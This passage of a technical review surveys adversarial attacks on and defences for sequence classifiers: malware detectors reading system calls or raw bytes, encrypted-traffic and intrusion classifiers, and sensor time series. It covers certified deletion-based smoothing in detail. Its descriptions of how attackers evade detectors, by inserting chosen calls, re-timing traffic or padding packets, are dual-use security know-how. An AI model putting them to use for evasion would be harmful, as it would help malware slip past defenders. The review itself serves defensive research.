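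Sequence squeezing did best against adaptive attacks, and it takes little computation because it classifies each input only twice. Rosenberg and colleagues say their methods cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 15% when the attacker ignores the defence. An adaptive attacker still beat sequence squeezing 61% of the time in a test that stopped after ten rounds, and might do better with more.

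They argue that partial protection has value when an attacker has invested in one piece of malware and would have to build another if that one were blocked. It has much less value against an attacker who has several to choose from. If attempts were independent, a defence with a recall of 38.76% would have about a 0.008% chance of blocking ten in a row.

A version for packets could merge similar sizes, for example by rounding them to the nearest 100 bytes. As with other features, rounding would undo some small changes but not others. It would not remove extra packets or changes in timing.

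### Training sequence models on altered sequences

Adversarial training did worst in the adaptive test, which is surprising given its record on images. However, Rosenberg and colleagues generated 14,000 altered samples once and added them to the training set in place of unaltered malware, whereas PGD training attacks the current model at every step. The result is evidence against training on a fixed set of altered samples, but it doesn't show how well PGD training would work on system calls.

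Sharon and colleagues tried something similar against TANTRA. They trained three simple classifiers on benign traffic and three re-timed attacks, then tested them on a fourth. On average, the classifiers caught 45.93% of the malicious traffic, with a false positive rate of 20.97%. But results varied sharply between attacks. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent, caught all the traffic from two of the attacks, with no false positives, but none from the other two. Training on some re-timed attacks therefore does not necessarily help detect others.

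Han and colleagues removed the features that their attack manipulated most, which cut the evasion rate by more than half in most cases. Sharon and colleagues doubt that this defence would stop TANTRA, because an attack that imitates benign timing doesn't depend on a few weak features.

### Classifiers of encrypted traffic

Much of the recent work on packet sequences concerns encrypted traffic. A classifier can't read the contents, so it infers the application or website from packet sizes, directions and timing, or from the raw bytes. The person altering the traffic may be a criminal evading a detector or an ordinary user protecting their privacy. In privacy research, "defence" therefore often means the alteration itself. "Robust" can also mislead. In *UDFS* (2025), it refers to handling traffic from classes missing from the training data, which involves no attacker.

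*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) re-evaluates such classifiers and finds that ordinary disturbances hardly affect them. Adding 25 milliseconds of random delay lowered macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over all classes, by 0.025, and losing 5% of packets lowered it by 0.011. Among deliberate changes, only those that destroyed the information in packet sizes worked, and they added a lot of traffic or delay. Random delay is a weak test, though, so evasion may take less added traffic or delay than these results suggest. In the malware experiments above, adding random calls evaded the undefended LSTM only 23% of the time, while adding chosen calls evaded it nearly every time.

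*Tracing the Chain* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests a detector of stepping-stone attacks by adding dummy packets and random delays. In these attacks, an intruder connects through a chain of hijacked computers. The heaviest setting delays three-quarters of the packets by up to a second. An intruder who knew the model would choose which packets to delay instead of relying on random delays.

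*NetGuise* (2026) offers a stricter test of classifiers that label a connection from its first few packets. It chooses the padding and delay for each packet to make the traffic resemble a particular class, while keeping the number, order and direction of packets and respecting limits on packet size, bandwidth and delay. In its main experiments, the attacker sees the whole stretch of traffic in advance. This isn't possible in a live connection, so a separate set of experiments uses only the packets sent so far.

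Transformers are now common in this field, and they are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) compares four of them, including ET-BERT and its own model, Nepco, on traffic from electric-vehicle chargers. All four were more sensitive to changes in the bytes that mattered most to their predictions than to random changes. After training on altered samples, they kept a macro-F1 above 0.84 at every level of alteration tested.

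*RepTC* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small classifiers that run on household and industrial devices. Inserting bytes at packet boundaries lowered their performance at all four insertion rates. Training on such insertions helped substantially but lowered performance on unaltered traffic.

In both papers the training alterations resembled those in the test, so the gains are probably an upper limit on how much the defences would help against other attacks. TAD's detectors, described earlier, did little better than chance against one attack after training on another. Neither set of alterations was made by searching the retrained model for new weaknesses. Changing important bytes may produce packets that no computer would accept, whereas inserting bytes is closer to what an attacker could do.

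### Certificates for edits

Gaussian smoothing adds noise to every feature, which is impossible when the features are system calls or bytes of a program. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead makes many copies of a sequence, deletes each item in each copy with probability p_del, classifies the shortened copies and takes a vote.

Deletion alone protects against all three kinds of edit. Suppose the classifier predicts the correct class on a share μ of the copies, and an attacker substitutes r items. All r altered items vanish from a copy with probability p_delʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original sequence. In the worst case, every other copy gets the wrong class. The correct class therefore keeps a share of at least

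μ − 1 + p_delʳ.

Huang and colleagues prove that this bound also holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. With two classes and an ordinary majority vote, the prediction can't change while the bound is at least one half, so the certified radius is

r* = ⌊ln(1.5 − μ) / ln p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p_del = 0.8 and μ = 0.95, the bound is 0.75 after one edit, 0.59 after two and 0.46 after three, so the radius is 2. In practice the system estimates μ from a sample of copies, as in Gaussian smoothing, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

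They applied the method to MalConv, a network that detects Windows malware from the raw bytes of a file.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | None |
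| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

On Sleipnir2, the detector loses little accuracy when it reads only one byte in 200. At that setting, 91% of test files were both correctly classified and certified against any 128 edits. The loss was much larger on VTFeed, where a radius of 68 bytes lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points.

These radii are small compared with the files, since 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical one, but they aren't trivial. Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written malware rules on VTFeed and found that 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with fewer edits than the certificate covers. They also moved the voting threshold in favour of "malicious", since attackers have little reason to disguise harmless files. This raised the median radius for malware to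 as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

Real attacks often make far more edits than the certified radius covers. Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks with no limit on edits, and four went well beyond the radius. The smoothed model still had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six, and the success rate of one attack with no previously known defence fell by 20 percentage points.

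Results on packets are likely to be worse, because flows are much shorter than files. Even if every copy gets the right class, the certified radius can't exceed ln 0.5 / ln p_del, and the medians in the table are at or close to this ceiling. To certify three edits, the defender has to delete at least 79.4% of the items. That leaves over 50,000 bytes of a 250,000-byte file, but only about four packets of a 20-packet flow, too few for most classifiers to recognise an attack. The certificate also wouldn't cover an attacker who pads all 20 packets or changes their timing.

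*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the input, which suits data of varying length. On text, the median number of sequences covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of this size can correspond to only about five more edits, because a text of 100 words with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 10³⁰ variants with five words replaced.

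Gaussian smoothing can still be used with detectors that take a fixed set of numbers as input. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies only against changes to features that an attacker controls, and reports results at L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15. Its threat model lets the attacker shift each of those features by 0.05, which can produce a total L2 change of 0.19 to 0.26, so the certificates don't fully cover that threat model. They cover inserted packets only through the packets' effect on the features.

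### Continuous sensor series

A series of temperatures or electrical loads is much closer to an image than a sequence of packets or events is. Each reading is a number, the series often has a fixed length, and a small error in one reading usually produces another plausible reading. PGD, adversarial training and Gaussian smoothing therefore work on such data with few changes. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024), for example, treats two series as equivalent if the Lp norm of their difference is small, and *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) also uses certificates from the image literature.

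The norm still handles shifts in time badly. If a sensor records 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the peak arrives one step earlier, the series becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The L2 distance between the two series is 1.41, the same as if the attacker had removed the peak and raised a different reading to 1. Dynamic time warping stretches or shrinks a series in time before comparing it with another, so the distance between these two is zero. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) develops certified anomaly detection for this distance.

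Wasserstein distance, another alternative, measures how much of a signal has to move and how far. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies a certified defence for this distance, originally used on images, to series from a single sensor. Both distances suit sensor data better than Lp norms when readings arrive early or late. Neither accounts for physical relations between sensors, such as a tank's level rising when more water flows in than out, so a certificate may still cover series that no real plant could produce.
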